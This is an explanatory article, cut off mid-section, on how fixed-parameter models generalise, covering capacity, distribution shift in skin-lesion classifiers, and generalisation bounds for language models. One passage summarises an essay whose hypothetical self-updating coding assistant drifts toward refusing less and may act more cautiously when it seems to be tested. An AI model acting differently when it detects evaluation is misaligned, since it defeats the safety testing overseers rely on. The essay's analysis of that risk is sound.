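# How models with a fixed number of parameters generalise to deployment data they were not trained on

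## What makes a model parametric and its capacity fixed

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on numbers, called parameters, that an algorithm has adjusted to fit data. Examples include spam filters, medical image readers and chatbots. For most models, the designers choose the number of parameters before training begins, and the adjusting stops before release. People then use the model on inputs that its training data did not contain, and correct behaviour on such inputs is called generalisation. A model of limited size cannot store an answer for every input, so it has to rely on patterns that carry over from the training data. It is difficult to know in advance how far those patterns will carry over.

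### Parameters, loss and the held-out test

The adjustable numbers in a model are its parameters. In a neural network, they set the strength of connections between simple computing units and are also called weights. The *Introduction* to the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning compares parameters to knobs. Each setting of the knobs gives a different program, all the programs the knobs can produce form a family, and a learning algorithm uses data to pick one member of the family. In everyday usage, "model" can refer to a trained model, a family or a whole method, as Wolfram's *how it works* points out. This causes confusion because "the model has a fixed size" can be true of a trained network but false of the method that produced it.

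A skin-lesion classifier diagnoses moles and other lesions from photographs that dermatologists take through a dermatoscope, a lit magnifying instrument. Vaussenat, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroPlast*, trained such a classifier with 13.5 million parameters on HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 images in seven diagnostic classes.

Training needs a measure of error. A loss function gives each prediction a number, high when the prediction is far from the right answer (the label), and the learning algorithm adjusts the parameters to lower the average over the n training examples:

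average training loss = (1/n) Σ loss(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

Here x_i is an image, y_i is its label and f_θ is the program with parameters θ. The developers want to lower the expected loss over the whole population of cases, which statisticians call the risk. The average loss over the training data is called the empirical risk. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* says that training lowers the empirical risk in the hope that the risk will also fall.

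The training distribution is the source of the training examples, together with the probabilities of the different cases in it. For HAM10000, the source is the patients, cameras and doctors of certain hospitals in Austria and Australia, according to *BenchMD* (2023), a benchmark of medical data. The deployment distribution is the corresponding source for the cases that arrive once the model is in use.

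To estimate how well a model generalises, developers keep some examples out of training and measure the error on those. Murphy's textbook *Machine Learning* treats the error on a large, independent test set as an approximation to the expected error on future data. If photographs of the same mole appear in both the training and test sets, the test set is not independent, because it contains a near copy of a training example. This is one form of contamination. Vaussenat and colleagues kept all photographs of each lesion on the same side of the split and measured 79.5% accuracy. Even a clean split draws both sets from the same source, so using the test score to estimate future performance assumes that future cases will come from that source too. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes this as the default assumption of ordinary training, and gives the example of a company that trains a cat detector,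 ships it inside a cat door and never updates it.

### Linear regression and nearest neighbours

Murphy calls a model parametric if it has a fixed number of parameters, and non-parametric if that number grows with the amount of training data. The term "non-parametric" is misleading, since such models can have many parameters. Formally, a parametric model is a family of functions f_θ, where θ is a list of k numbers and k is finite and chosen before anyone sees the data.

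Linear regression is a simple parametric model. To predict y from x, it assumes y = θ₁ + θ₂x and finds the values of θ₁ and θ₂ that best fit the data. It has two parameters whether the training set contains ten points or ten million. *An Intuitive Tutorial to Gaussian Process Regression* (2020) explains that the method assumes the parameters capture all the information in the data, so predictions no longer depend on the training set once the parameters are known. The analyst can therefore delete the training set after fitting.

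The nearest-neighbour method keeps every training example. For a new input, it finds the K closest stored examples and counts their labels. If K is 3 and two of the three neighbours are melanomas, the estimated probability of melanoma is 2/3. With K = 1, the error on the training data is zero because each training image is its own nearest neighbour and the method returns its stored label, so a perfect training score is not evidence that the method will generalise. It can still do so. Murphy cites a classical result that, as the data grow without limit, the method's error can come within a factor of two of the best possible.

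That guarantee needs a lot of data when inputs have many dimensions. Murphy calculates that, for examples spread evenly through a ten-dimensional cube, a search must cover 80% of the range along every dimension to collect the nearest 10% of them, and 63% to collect the nearest 1%. The nearest neighbours can therefore be far away. A parametric model avoids this problem by assuming something about the form of the relationship between inputs and outputs, and that assumption also determines its predictions away from the data. A fitted line continues straight indefinitely, whereas the nearest-neighbour method repeats the closest stored label however distant it is. Either prediction may be badly wrong, and the analyst cannot tell which from the training data.

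### Three meanings of capacity

The "fixed capacity" of a parametric model can mean its parameter count, the richness of its function class, or the number of bits it can store. Two models can match on one of these measures and differ on another.

The parameter count is k, which is two for the line and 13.5 million for the skin classifier. It is easy to report and, within one kind of model, a fair guide to flexibility. Murphy fits polynomials to 21 data points. The degree-20 polynomial has 21 coefficients, so it can pass through every point, but it swings wildly between them.

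The richness of a function class, meaning what the family can express, is usually measured by its VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis). This is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way using two labels. A straight boundary in the plane can do this for some sets of three points but for no set of four. A sine wave whose only parameter is its frequency can do it for sets of any size. Lecture slides from IIT Kharagpur describe how theorists use such measures to bound the gap between training error and error on new data. According to the slides, effective capacity also depends on the optimiser, the procedure that searches for good parameters, because a family may contain functions that the search never finds. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, treats the function class, the training dynamics and the data as one coupled system, which makes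 the class alone a poor description of a deep network.

The number of bits a model can store depends on the precision of its parameters. A real number with infinitely many digits could encode an entire dataset, so fixing the number of real-valued parameters does not by itself limit how much a model can store. Computers and brains work with finite precision. The textbook chapter *basic concepts* therefore treats the number of bits that one connection can store as a fundamental question, and considers connections with a precision of only a few bits, or one.

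At 32 bits per parameter, a common format, the skin classifier's weights occupy 432 million bits, or 54 megabytes, which is the upper limit on what they can store. The 10,015 training images, at 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, take up about 1.5 gigabytes uncompressed, so the network could not hold them pixel by pixel. It has ample room to memorise every label, however, because a label with seven possible values needs under three bits, and all the labels together need some 28,000 bits, less than a hundredth of one percent of the limit. Experimenters have had to measure how many bits per parameter training actually fills.

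### Why neural networks are hard to place

Any trained network is parametric by Murphy's definition. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning* agrees, but recommends thinking of networks as non-parametric because they usually have many more parameters than they need to fit the training data. They therefore tend to fit it perfectly, as the nearest-neighbour method with K = 1 does. The skin classifier, for example, has over 1,300 parameters for every image. Jacot and colleagues also proved in 2018 that certain networks, as they grow infinitely wide, become equivalent to kernel methods, which are non-parametric and predict by weighing a new input's similarity to the training examples. The textbook notes that this limit may not fully explain the networks people use in practice.

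*Some models are useful, but how do we know which ones?* (2022), a taxonomy of statistical models, similarly places Bayesian neural networks between parametric and non-parametric models. These networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights, are formally parametric but behave more like non-parametric models.

The other difficulty is that developers take the data into account when they choose a network's size. They have worked out explicit rules for language models. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) advised that for every tenfold increase in computing power, the model should grow fivefold and the number of examples processed only twofold. After training over 400 models, Rae, Vinyals, Sifre and colleagues concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that size and data should grow in equal proportion. Their 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla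 then beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher with the same computing budget and four times the data. Later work has largely supported equal growth, although *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) notes that the best ratio depends on the quality of the data.

Developers have since moved away from the ratio. Under the Chinchilla rule, a 10-billion-parameter model should train on about 205 billion tokens, according to *More Compute Is What You Need* (2024), but developers of newer models, including Llama 3, have used around ten times what the rule prescribes. The extra training is worth paying for because smaller models are cheaper to run. Developers still choose a model's size based on the data and the budget, but they use a different formula.

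Statisticians study procedures like this as sieve estimation, in which the analyst fits an ordinary parametric model but uses a bigger one when the sample is bigger. *Asymptotic Properties of Neural Network Sieve Estimators* (2019) develops the idea for networks with a single hidden layer. The aim is consistency, meaning that the estimate converges on the true function as data accumulate. For a similar network, *Nonparametric Value-at-Risk via Sieve Estimation* (2022) states the condition that the number of terms must grow without limit, but more slowly than the sample. The Chinchilla rule does not meet this condition, because it keeps a constant ratio of roughly twenty tokens per parameter, so the number of parameters grows as fast as the data. The theory is therefore only an analogy for language models and does not guarantee that they are consistent.

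*The Future of Data Analysis in the Neurosciences* (2016) distinguishes parametric models, which analysts can enlarge by hand, from non-parametric models, which grow automatically. A laboratory that follows a scaling rule falls somewhere in between, depending on whether one classifies the trained network or the procedure that produced it. Chinchilla has a fixed 70 billion parameters, but the procedure behind it resembles a non-parametric method because it would have produced a larger network given a larger budget and more text. For behaviour after release, the trained network is the relevant object, since that is what users receive.

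### What stays fixed after release

A model with a fixed number of parameters does not necessarily have fixed parameter values. Modern systems also combine a network with text and files that can change while the network stays the same.

| System | The weights | What changes during use | Does its description grow with data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights with a long prompt | Number and values fixed | The text in the prompt, up to a maximum length | No |
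| Frozen weights with a retrieval store | Number and values fixed | The documents in the store | Yes, as operators add documents |
| Frozen weights with a persistent memory | Number and values fixed | Notes saved from earlier sessions | Yes, as people use the system |
| Weights updated during use | Number fixed, values change | The function from inputs to outputs | No |

The long prompt is the mildest case. A user can paste in fifty worked examples, and the answer will then depend on data present at the moment of prediction, much as with nearest neighbours. But the examples are part of the input, only so many fit, and a new conversation starts without them. With a retrieval store, a search program finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. The system as a whole is then non-parametric, even though the weights don't change. A persistent memory works in much the same way, but it stores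 the users' own conversations, so two people using the same weights may have rather different assistants. A network that keeps training in service, shown in the last row, is still parametric in the textbook sense because it still has k parameters, but its behaviour on any given input may change from one week to the next.

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, an essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (January 2026), argues that safety testing depends on that last row staying empty. Today's large language models are trained, frozen, evaluated and then deployed. A government institute tests a model M and reports on it, and the report is informative because users then get M. Developers release new versions in discrete steps, and they or others can test each one again. If the weights instead updated with every conversation, users would get M′,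 M″ and so on, and the report would describe a model that no longer exists.

The essay follows an imaginary coding assistant through six months of such updating. The assistant learns about software exploits from security researchers who discuss them for good reasons. Most users who push back against its refusals turn out to be legitimate, so it refuses less and less. It might also become more cautious in conversations that look like tests. Constant re-testing doesn't easily solve these problems, because the tests become part of the model's training data. The proposed remedies include a measurable limit on drift that triggers re-evaluation when exceeded, and a structural separation between the parts that hold safety behaviour and the parts that keep learning. By the essay's own account, none of these is fully developed.

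The logic is sound as far as it goes, but the scenarios are thought experiments, and the essay doesn't measure how fast a real system would drift. It also states that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models and was probably still fairly far off. Its sharp distinction between weights and stored documents has a practical basis, because an operator can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. Still, an institute that tests a model with an empty memory has not tested the system a user has after a year of saved notes. Frozen weights guarantee that the model computes the same function, but its inputs can still change.

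### Four ways the data can shift

Now freeze the skin classifier and move it to another clinic. Any difference between the training and the deployment distribution counts as distribution shift, and the standard types come from two ways of splitting the joint probability of image x and diagnosis y:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

**Covariate shift** changes p(x), the mix of images, but not p(y | x), the probability of each diagnosis given the image. The new clinic has different equipment, so its images look different. *Vision transformer-based uncertainty quantification for triaging skin lesions* lists polarised and non-polarised lenses, field of view, ambient light and sensor noise among the things that vary. The assumption that p(y | x) stays the same can fail. If the new camera blurs fine detail, smudged images, which used to come almost always from harmless moles, may now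 also come from melanomas.

**Label shift** changes p(y), how common each diagnosis is, but not p(x | y), what each disease looks like. It is the natural assumption when the label causes the features, as diseases cause symptoms. The classifier's sensitivity (the share of melanomas it flags) and specificity (the share of other lesions it clears) stay the same, but the probability that a flagged lesion is a melanoma changes. The review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* reports a study of 603 lesions, 95 of them melanomas, in which an algorithm reached 96.8% sensitivity and 37.4% specificity. Those rates imply that about 22% of the lesions it flagged were melanomas. In a clinic where melanomas make up 2% of lesions, that share would be about 3%.

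**Concept shift** changes p(y | x), so the same image now has a different correct answer. *BenchMD* groups actinic keratoses (rough, sun-damaged patches) and squamous cell carcinoma under one label, on the grounds that they lie on a continuum. At a clinic that labels them separately, the classifier's combined label would be wrong even on images identical to those it trained on. The same effect can occur when clinics confirm diagnoses by different methods.

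**Subpopulation shift** changes the proportions of groups in the population but not the groups themselves. Suppose, with invented figures, that the classifier is right for 95% of patients with lighter skin and 75% of those with darker skin. Its overall accuracy is about 94% where 96% of patients have lighter skin but 85% where half do, although nothing has changed for any individual patient. Teaching notes on the University of Pennsylvania's *distribution shift* page treat changes over subgroups as largely a separate property from the other types, and a new mix of patients will indeed often change both p(x) and p(y).

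Researchers can imitate single shifts by splitting their data. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (2023) holds out all the images from one hospital to create an acquisition shift, and uses lesion subtypes to create what it calls a manifestation shift. In real deployments, several things can change at once. Of the three skin collections in *BenchMD*, one comes from Spain, one from Austria and Australia, and one from Brazil. They also cover different years, and the Brazilian images were taken with smartphones instead of dermatoscopes. Chamarthi (2023), in *Mitigating the Influence of Domain Shift in Skin Lesion Classification*, tested methods that adapt a classifier with unlabelled images from the new source. The methods generally helped classifiers tell melanomas from ordinary moles across types of shift, though less consistently where datasets were small or imbalanced.

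The size of a drop in performance can rule out some causes, though it seldom identifies the actual one. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* describes an analysis of a 2019 skin-imaging competition in which the best algorithm's balanced accuracy fell from 82.0% on familiar data to 58.8% on a set designed to reflect clinical variety. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates for each diagnosis, so label shift alone, a change in how common the known diagnoses are, would not have lowered it. Diagnoses absent from the training data were particularly hard to classify. *MEL-IA*, a hospital system for classifying skin lesions, had a sensitivity to melanoma of 0.88 in cross-validation (repeated held-out tests on its own data) and 0.60 on HAM10000, an outside collection. Label shift alone would have left sensitivity near 0.88, so either the melanomas in HAM10000 looked different or its doctors used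 different criteria to diagnose melanoma.

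## What theory guarantees when new data resemble the training data

Suppose the skin classifier is used only in the clinics that supplied its training images, so new patients come from the same source as earlier ones. Statisticians can then prove an upper limit on its error rate in two ways. They can test the finished model on fresh examples, which gives a tight limit for a model of any size. They can also start from the model's error on its training data and add a penalty for capacity. For a large network, the classical penalty is so big that the limit is useless, although theorists have since found ways to shrink the penalty.

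### What a fresh test set guarantees

Call the model's true error rate e and its error rate on n test items ê. A poor model could get a good score by luck, and lecture slides from RPI introduce Hoeffding's inequality (1963) as the way to calculate how likely that is. If the test items are independent draws from the deployment distribution, then

P(e − ê ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05, for 95% confidence, and solving for t gives t = √(ln 20 / (2n)). With 10,000 test items, t is about 0.012. If a model gets 5% of the items wrong, its true error rate is therefore below about 6.2%, with 95% confidence. The 95% refers to the procedure, which would give too low a limit for at most one test set in twenty.

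The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula for the margin of error, because the developers finished the model before anyone drew the test items. Each item is therefore like a toss of a coin with an unknown bias, whether the model is a two-parameter line or a chatbot. The margin shrinks with the square root of n, the number of test items, so halving it takes four times as many items. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* calculates that a margin of one percentage point requires roughly 15,000 examples.

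Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, an error rate near 50%, where chance fluctuations are largest. When a model makes no mistakes in n trials, a direct calculation gives a tighter bound. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. By this "rule of three", a model with no failures in 10,000 trials may still have a failure rate of up to 0.03%, which would mean 3,000 failures in 10 million uses.

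| Independent test items | Margin above the measured error rate | Highest failure rate if none failed | Failures this allows in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.2 points | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 points | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.12 points | 0.0003% | 30 |

To rule out a failure rate above one in a million with 95% confidence, developers would need about three million trials without a failure. That is feasible if a program can check the answers, but not if a dermatologist has to.

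The guarantee also concerns an average over all cases. If 1% of patients belong to some group, a test set of 10,000 contains only about a hundred of them, and the margin for that group alone is 12 points. Repeated photographs also reduce the effective sample size. Because 10,000 pictures of 2,000 moles are not independent draws, they may give little more precision than 2,000 independent pictures would.

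### What happens when developers reuse the test set

The calculation above applies to one model that nobody adjusted in response to the test, but developers usually test many. If 20 models each have a 5% chance of a misleading score, the chance that at least one score is misleading can be as high as 100%, so the original margin gives no assurance about whichever model scored best. If all 20 models were ready before the test, developers can keep the overall chance to at most 5% by allowing each model a 0.25% chance of a misleading score, which raises the margin only from 1.2 to 1.7 points.

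Guarantees are harder to give when developers see one model's score before designing the next, a problem that Dive into Deep Learning calls adaptive overfitting. A test of 10,000 items has 10,001 possible scores, and each might have led to a different second model. Each pair of scores might have led to a different third model, and so on. A guarantee has to cover every model the developers might have built, and by the twentieth round the worst-case margin is more than 9 percentage points. In the extreme case, if each item has two possible labels, a developer could change one prediction at a time and see whether the score rose or fell. After about 10,000 submissions, the developer would know every label and could get a perfect score with a model that had learned nothing.

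Developers rarely behave as the worst-case analyses assume, and the textbook suggests that these analyses may be too conservative. It recommends using each test set as rarely as possible and keeping several, so that an old one can become a tuning set after each round. Readers of a published score usually can't tell how many earlier models the same test helped to shape.

### Why a guarantee from training error depends on capacity

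Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply directly to the training examples, because the learning algorithm chose the model for its low error on those examples. A guarantee based on training error therefore has to hold for every model the algorithm could have chosen.

Suppose there are |H| of them. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, a rule known as the union bound. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each model and adding up gives

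P(some model's true error exceeds its training error by t or more) ≤ |H| · exp(−2nt²)

Lecture slides from Georgia Tech give the version that covers errors in both directions, which has an extra factor of 2. Setting the right-hand side to a chosen failure probability δ and solving for t gives the finite-class bound:

t = √((ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

A model on a computer always belongs to a finite class. If its parameters take up B bits in total, there are at most 2^B possible models, so ln |H| is B × ln 2 and the main term is √(B ln 2 / 2n). Take an image classifier with 25 million parameters of 32 bits each and 1.2 million training images. B is 800 million, and the main term is

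√(800,000,000 × 0.693 / 2,400,000) ≈ 15

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a proof that it is at most 15 above the training error is useless. Theorists call such a bound vacuous. The bound's main term would fall to 1 with about 277 million training images and to 0.05 with about 111 billion. This argument can't show that the classifier will do well, but that isn't evidence that it will do badly.

The formula also breaks down when parameters are real numbers, since the class is then infinite. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis got round this by counting labellings instead of models. Two lines with slightly different slopes are different models, but they usually divide a given set of points in the same way. Let m(n) be the largest number of distinct ways in which a class can assign two labels to n points. In this notation, the VC dimension is the largest n for which m(n) equals 2ⁿ. Beyond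 that size, m(n) grows only like a power of n. The bound that Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved in 1971 is, in the form that the Georgia Tech slides give,

e ≤ ê + √((8/n) · ln(4m(2n)/δ))

where ê is now the training error. The 2n appears because the proof compares the training set with an imaginary second set of the same size.

The bound is informative for simple models. A linear classifier with ten inputs has a VC dimension of 11, so with a million training examples its true error is at most about 3.4 percentage points above its training error, with 95% confidence. A fresh test set of the same size would give a margin of 0.12 points. The sine wave with an adjustable frequency has an infinite VC dimension, so m(2n) is 2^(2n) and the extra term stays above 3 however many examples there are, which makes the bound uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

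Deep networks are closer to the sine wave, with a VC dimension too high for the bound to be useful in practice. Dive into Deep Learning estimates that a guarantee of this kind might require trillions of examples or more, on tasks where networks generalise well from thousands. Larger networks often generalise better, even though their VC dimension is higher. The bound has to hold for the worst function in the class, and large networks can fit even randomly assigned labels, so the class includes functions that fit the training data and fail on new data. A theorem that explains why a particular trained network does well has to take into account which function training found.

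### How short descriptions shrink the penalty

The union bound gives every model an equal share of the failure probability δ, but equal shares aren't necessary. Before seeing the data, an analyst can assign each model h a weight P(h), with weights that add up to no more than 1, and allow that model a failure probability of δ × P(h). The same algebra then gives each model its own margin:

t(h) = √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

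Compression bounds give large weights to models with short descriptions, which makes their margins small. The analyst fixes a coding scheme in advance, and a model that takes C bits to describe gets a weight of about 2^(−C), so ln(1/P(h)) is about C × ln 2, plus a small allowance for marking where the description ends. The margin depends on the length of this description rather than the model's raw size. If a program could regenerate the 800-million-bit image classifier from a description of 35,000 bits, or about 4 kilobytes, the margin with 1.2 million images would be 10 points instead of 1,500.

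This is a simple case of the PAC-Bayes approach. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", where "probably" refers to the confidence level and "approximately" to the margin. In the general case, the analyst starts with a probability distribution over models (the prior) and has another after training (the posterior). The penalty depends on how far the posterior is from the prior. When the posterior is a single model h, the penalty reduces to ln(1/P(h)).

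With this method, developers can train however they like, because the margin depends only on the final model's description and its training error. But the prior must not depend on the training examples, and the guarantee covers only the compressed model, which may perform much worse than the original.

### Bounds for language models

Language models learn by predicting the next token, a word or fragment of a word, from the text before it. Tokens in the same document depend on one another, which violates the theory's assumption of independent draws. Hoeffding's inequality also needs a loss with an upper limit, and the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, has none. The standard way to limit the loss is to mix the model's predictions with a small amount of uniform guessing, which keeps every token's probability above a fixed minimum.

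Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, dealt with the first problem by treating each whole document as one example. That leaves few examples relative to the size of the model, so the model's description has to be extremely short. They retrained GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, by adjusting only a short list of numbers that fixed matrices expanded into changes to the weights. This guaranteed that the model's top prediction is wrong at most 96.41% of the time, compared with 99.99% for random guessing. It also guaranteed a loss of at most 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for guessing.

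These were the first bounds for language models to beat guessing, but compression had badly damaged the model. It often wrote ungrammatical text, and its measured loss on held-out text was 10.53 bits, compared with 4.35 for ordinary GPT-2 small. The bound for the ordinary version was 70.76 bits, which is worse than guessing, so the theory gave no useful guarantee for the model people would actually want to use. Lotfi and colleagues also found that the bounds in bits improved for larger networks, which they took as evidence against the idea that large language models merely get better at reciting their training data. However, the improvement was slight, with bounds between 11.95 and 12.10 bits for models with up to 849 million parameters.

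Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) then counted tokens instead of documents in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*. They used martingales, which describe fair games. In a fair game, a player may base each bet on everything that has happened so far, but the expected gain on the next bet is always zero. Similarly, a model has some expected loss on the next token given the text so far. The actual loss may be higher or lower, but the difference averages zero whatever came before, so the running total of these differences behaves like the player's winnings. Azuma's inequality limits such totals much as Hoeffding's inequality limits sums of independent draws, and n becomes the number of tokens.

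With 1.2 trillion tokens of text, the model's description no longer had to be tiny. Lotfi and colleagues used versions of Meta's LLaMA2 models with weights rounded to two bits each, which still write good text. They guaranteed a top-prediction error of at most 47.50% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 58.26% for the 70-billion-parameter one. The larger model had a lower training loss but a worse guarantee, because ten times as many weights need about ten times as many bits. At two bits per weight, the main term in the guarantee is about 6 percentage points for the small model and 20 for the large one.

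The token-level guarantee, however, covers only other possible continuations of the passages in the data, not new passages, because it holds each context fixed and redraws only the next token. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the quantity the guarantee bounds still matters. Many continuations are usually possible, so a model can't do well just by remembering the one it saw. Across GPT-2 models of different sizes, an estimate of this quantity also had a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other language tasks, although this is an observation about one family of models and not part of the theorem. The guarantee is most relevant when people start from training contexts, as in antibody design, where biologists propose changes to existing sequences.

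*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) tightened the result by accounting for how much the loss varies from token to token. When it varies little, the average loss converges faster than Azuma's inequality guarantees, and the largest penalty becomes proportional to the complexity, C, instead of √C. C is roughly the model's description length in bits, multiplied by ln 2 and divided by the number of training tokens. For a model trained on twenty tokens per parameter (the Chinchilla rule), with weights rounded to three bits, C is about 1/9, so this factor in the penalty falls from about 1/3 to 1/9.

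Finzi and colleagues work through a typical case with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, measuring loss in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits):

- The main complexity penalty is 11/9, or about 1.2 nats, where 11 is the loss from random guessing.
- Blending in uniform guesses adds about 0.47.
- Rounding the weights adds about 0.1.
- The variation in the loss adds about 0.03.

The total is about 1.8 nats per token. With a training loss of around 2 nats, the guaranteed loss is about 3.8 nats, compared with 11 nats for guessing. A loss of 2 nats is equivalent to choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens, and 3.8 nats to about 45. The guarantee is informative, but the gap developers observe between training and test loss is far smaller than 1.8 nats.

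In tests on Pythia, a family of openly published models, the bound improved with size, but at a fixed number of bits per weight the two large penalties stayed the same and only the two small ones shrank. A different way of measuring description length gives a stronger argument for improvement with scale. In this method, a sender and a receiver start with the same untrained network. The sender transmits the training text token by token, using the network's predictions to shorten the message, and after each token both apply the same training step. At the end, the receiver has the whole text and the trained network. The length of the message, minus the length it would have had if the finished network had made the predictions from the start, is an upper limit on the information in the network. For Pythia, this limit grew roughly with the square root of the number of parameters, so the information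 per training token falls as models grow. At Pythia's sizes, it gives looser bounds than counting bits, but Finzi and colleagues extrapolate that it would give tighter ones above around 20 to 30 billion parameters.

Developers now train on far more text than the Chinchilla rule prescribes, so their models should have better guarantees than this example. With ten times the data and nothing else changed, the two largest penalties would fall from about 1.7 nats to under 0.3. The guarantees would still apply to single next tokens in contexts from the training data. Finzi and colleagues note that it is not yet understood how to extend them to whole sequences, or to the quality of text that a model generates by itself.

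### A bound on whole answers

Users mostly care whether a complete answer is right, and Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) prove a bound on this in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes answers to a prompt, a program checks them (for example, by running tests on code), and the training algorithm makes the successful answers more likely.

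Zhu and colleagues started from Qwen3.5-4B, a published model with 4 billion parameters. Since every candidate model starts from the same published weights, those weights can count as part of the coding scheme, and only the update needs a description. To keep the update short, they first trained a "teacher" without regard to size. They then trained a "student" to match the teacher's token probabilities on answers the student had written. The student's update consisted of 3,984 numbers, each with one of five possible values. Fixed matrices expanded these numbers into changes across the network. The descriptions were between 3,426 and 7,987 bits long, less than a kilobyte.

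Another obstacle is that a language model samples its tokens from probabilities that differ from model to model, so the same prompt can produce a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. Zhu and colleagues address this by treating all the random numbers as if they were drawn beforehand, from a distribution that doesn't depend on the model. The answer is then a fixed function of the prompt, the random numbers and the model, so they can apply Hoeffding's inequality to the prompts and the random numbers separately.

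For mathematics, with 456,285 training prompts and a 7,726-bit update, the main penalty is √(7,726 × 0.693 / 912,570), or 7.7 points. The randomness of the answers adds about 1 point, and estimating the training accuracy from a sample of 4,096 prompts, with 64 answers to each, adds 2.2. For writing SQL database queries, with 2.5 million prompts, the main penalty is only 3.3 points. The totals, about 11 points for mathematics and 6 for SQL, match the ends of the range that Zhu and colleagues report for their four domains, which also included programming and general knowledge. In every domain, the guaranteed accuracy exceeded the starting model's measured accuracy, by 9 to 51 points.

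The guarantee covers, with 95% confidence, the student's average accuracy on new prompts from the same source as the training prompts, as judged by the same checking program. It does not cover the teacher, which was more accurate. The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' performance. Zhu and colleagues have not shown that such short updates work for much larger models. Some of the gain over the starting model may come from learning the required format, since a general-knowledge answer counted as correct only if it appeared inside a particular marker.

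Contamination is a more serious worry, because the proof assumes that the starting model is fixed independently of the training prompts. Qwen3.5 came out in February 2026, after several of the prompt collections were public, so its original training may have included some of them. If so, accuracy on those prompts could exceed accuracy on new ones by more than the theorem allows. The LLaMA2 bounds avoid this problem because they include the description length of the entire model.

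Holding out 10,000 of the mathematics prompts for testing would have taken much less work and given a tighter limit, with a margin of 1.2 points instead of 11. The same method could have given a margin for the teacher too. But the compression bound also helps explain why the model generalises. An update of 7,726 bits has less than a fiftieth of a bit for each of the 456,285 prompts, so it can't have stored their answers. It must have changed the model in a way that works for many prompts at once.

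### When the prompts come from a different source

Zhu and colleagues include a second theorem for prompts from a different distribution. For a model with a measured accuracy on m′ prompts from the new source, and n′ sampled answers to each, the true accuracy there is at least the measured accuracy minus

(1 + 1/√n′) · √(ln(2/δ) / 2m′)

The guarantee no longer depends on the description length, because the developers finished the model before anyone drew the new prompts. It is the guarantee for a fresh test set, with an allowance for the randomness of the answers. With 4,096 prompts and 64 answers to each, the margin is about 2.4 points.

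Applying the theorem to a new source requires prompts from that source and a program that can score the answers. Zhu and colleagues had both, and they tested each of the four students on the other three domains. All twelve guarantees beat guessing, and nine were higher than the starting model's accuracy. The student trained on mathematics gained most, with a guarantee on general knowledge 25.9 points above the starting model, whereas the one trained on SQL did worse at mathematics than the starting model. They had to run the tests to find this out, because the theorem gives no way to predict which combinations will do well. They state that the bounds fail when the domain changes and there is no labelled data from the new one, and they do not address live software tools whose behaviour shifts between training and deployment. A company cannot use the formula to limit errors on next year's prompts,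 because it does not yet have a sample of them.

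## What theory allows when the distribution changes

Suppose that every input has two features, x₁ and x₂, each equal to 0 or 1, and that the right answer is always x₁. In the training data, x₂ is always 0. A learning algorithm might find either the true rule, f = x₁, or the rule h = x₁ XOR x₂, where XOR ("exclusive or") equals 1 when exactly one feature is 1. Both rules give the same answers when x₂ is 0, so h has a training error of 0. If x₂ is always 1 in deployment, h is wrong on every input.

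Neither more data from the same source nor a held-out test would separate the two rules, because x₂ is 0 in both. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives a version of this example with pictures. A network learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs whose top-left pixel is always red, and is then shown a photograph in which that pixel is yellow. Nobody expects the network to start calling cats dogs, but the standard theorems can't rule it out because they only cover new photographs from the same source.

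The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the same puzzle in 1946. Let "grue" mean green until January 1, 2030, and blue thereafter. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so why expect emeralds to be green rather than blue in 2031? The usual answer is that "green" is simpler. Goodman replied that simplicity depends on vocabulary. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue until 2030, then green) would find "green" complicated, because they would have to define it as grue until 2030 and bleen thereafter. The XOR example has the same symmetry. If a sensor records z = x₁ XOR x₂ instead of x₁, then h is just z, and the true rule becomes z XOR x₂.

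With two binary features there are four possible inputs, and the training data cover only the two with x₂ = 0. The other two can be labelled in four ways. Any pair of predictions for them is right on both inputs under one labelling, on one input under two labellings, and on neither under the fourth, so its average accuracy is 50%. This is a small case of the no-free-lunch theorem, under which no learning algorithm beats guessing when averaged over every possible labelling of the unseen inputs. Any guarantee about unseen inputs therefore has to rest on some assumption about how they relate to the seen ones. The theorem doesn't imply that real models will fail, because it gives absurd labellings the same weight as sensible ones.

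### How much the error can grow when the mix of inputs changes

One such assumption limits how much likelier anything can become. Suppose that for every set of inputs E,

P_deployment(E) ≤ w × P_test(E)

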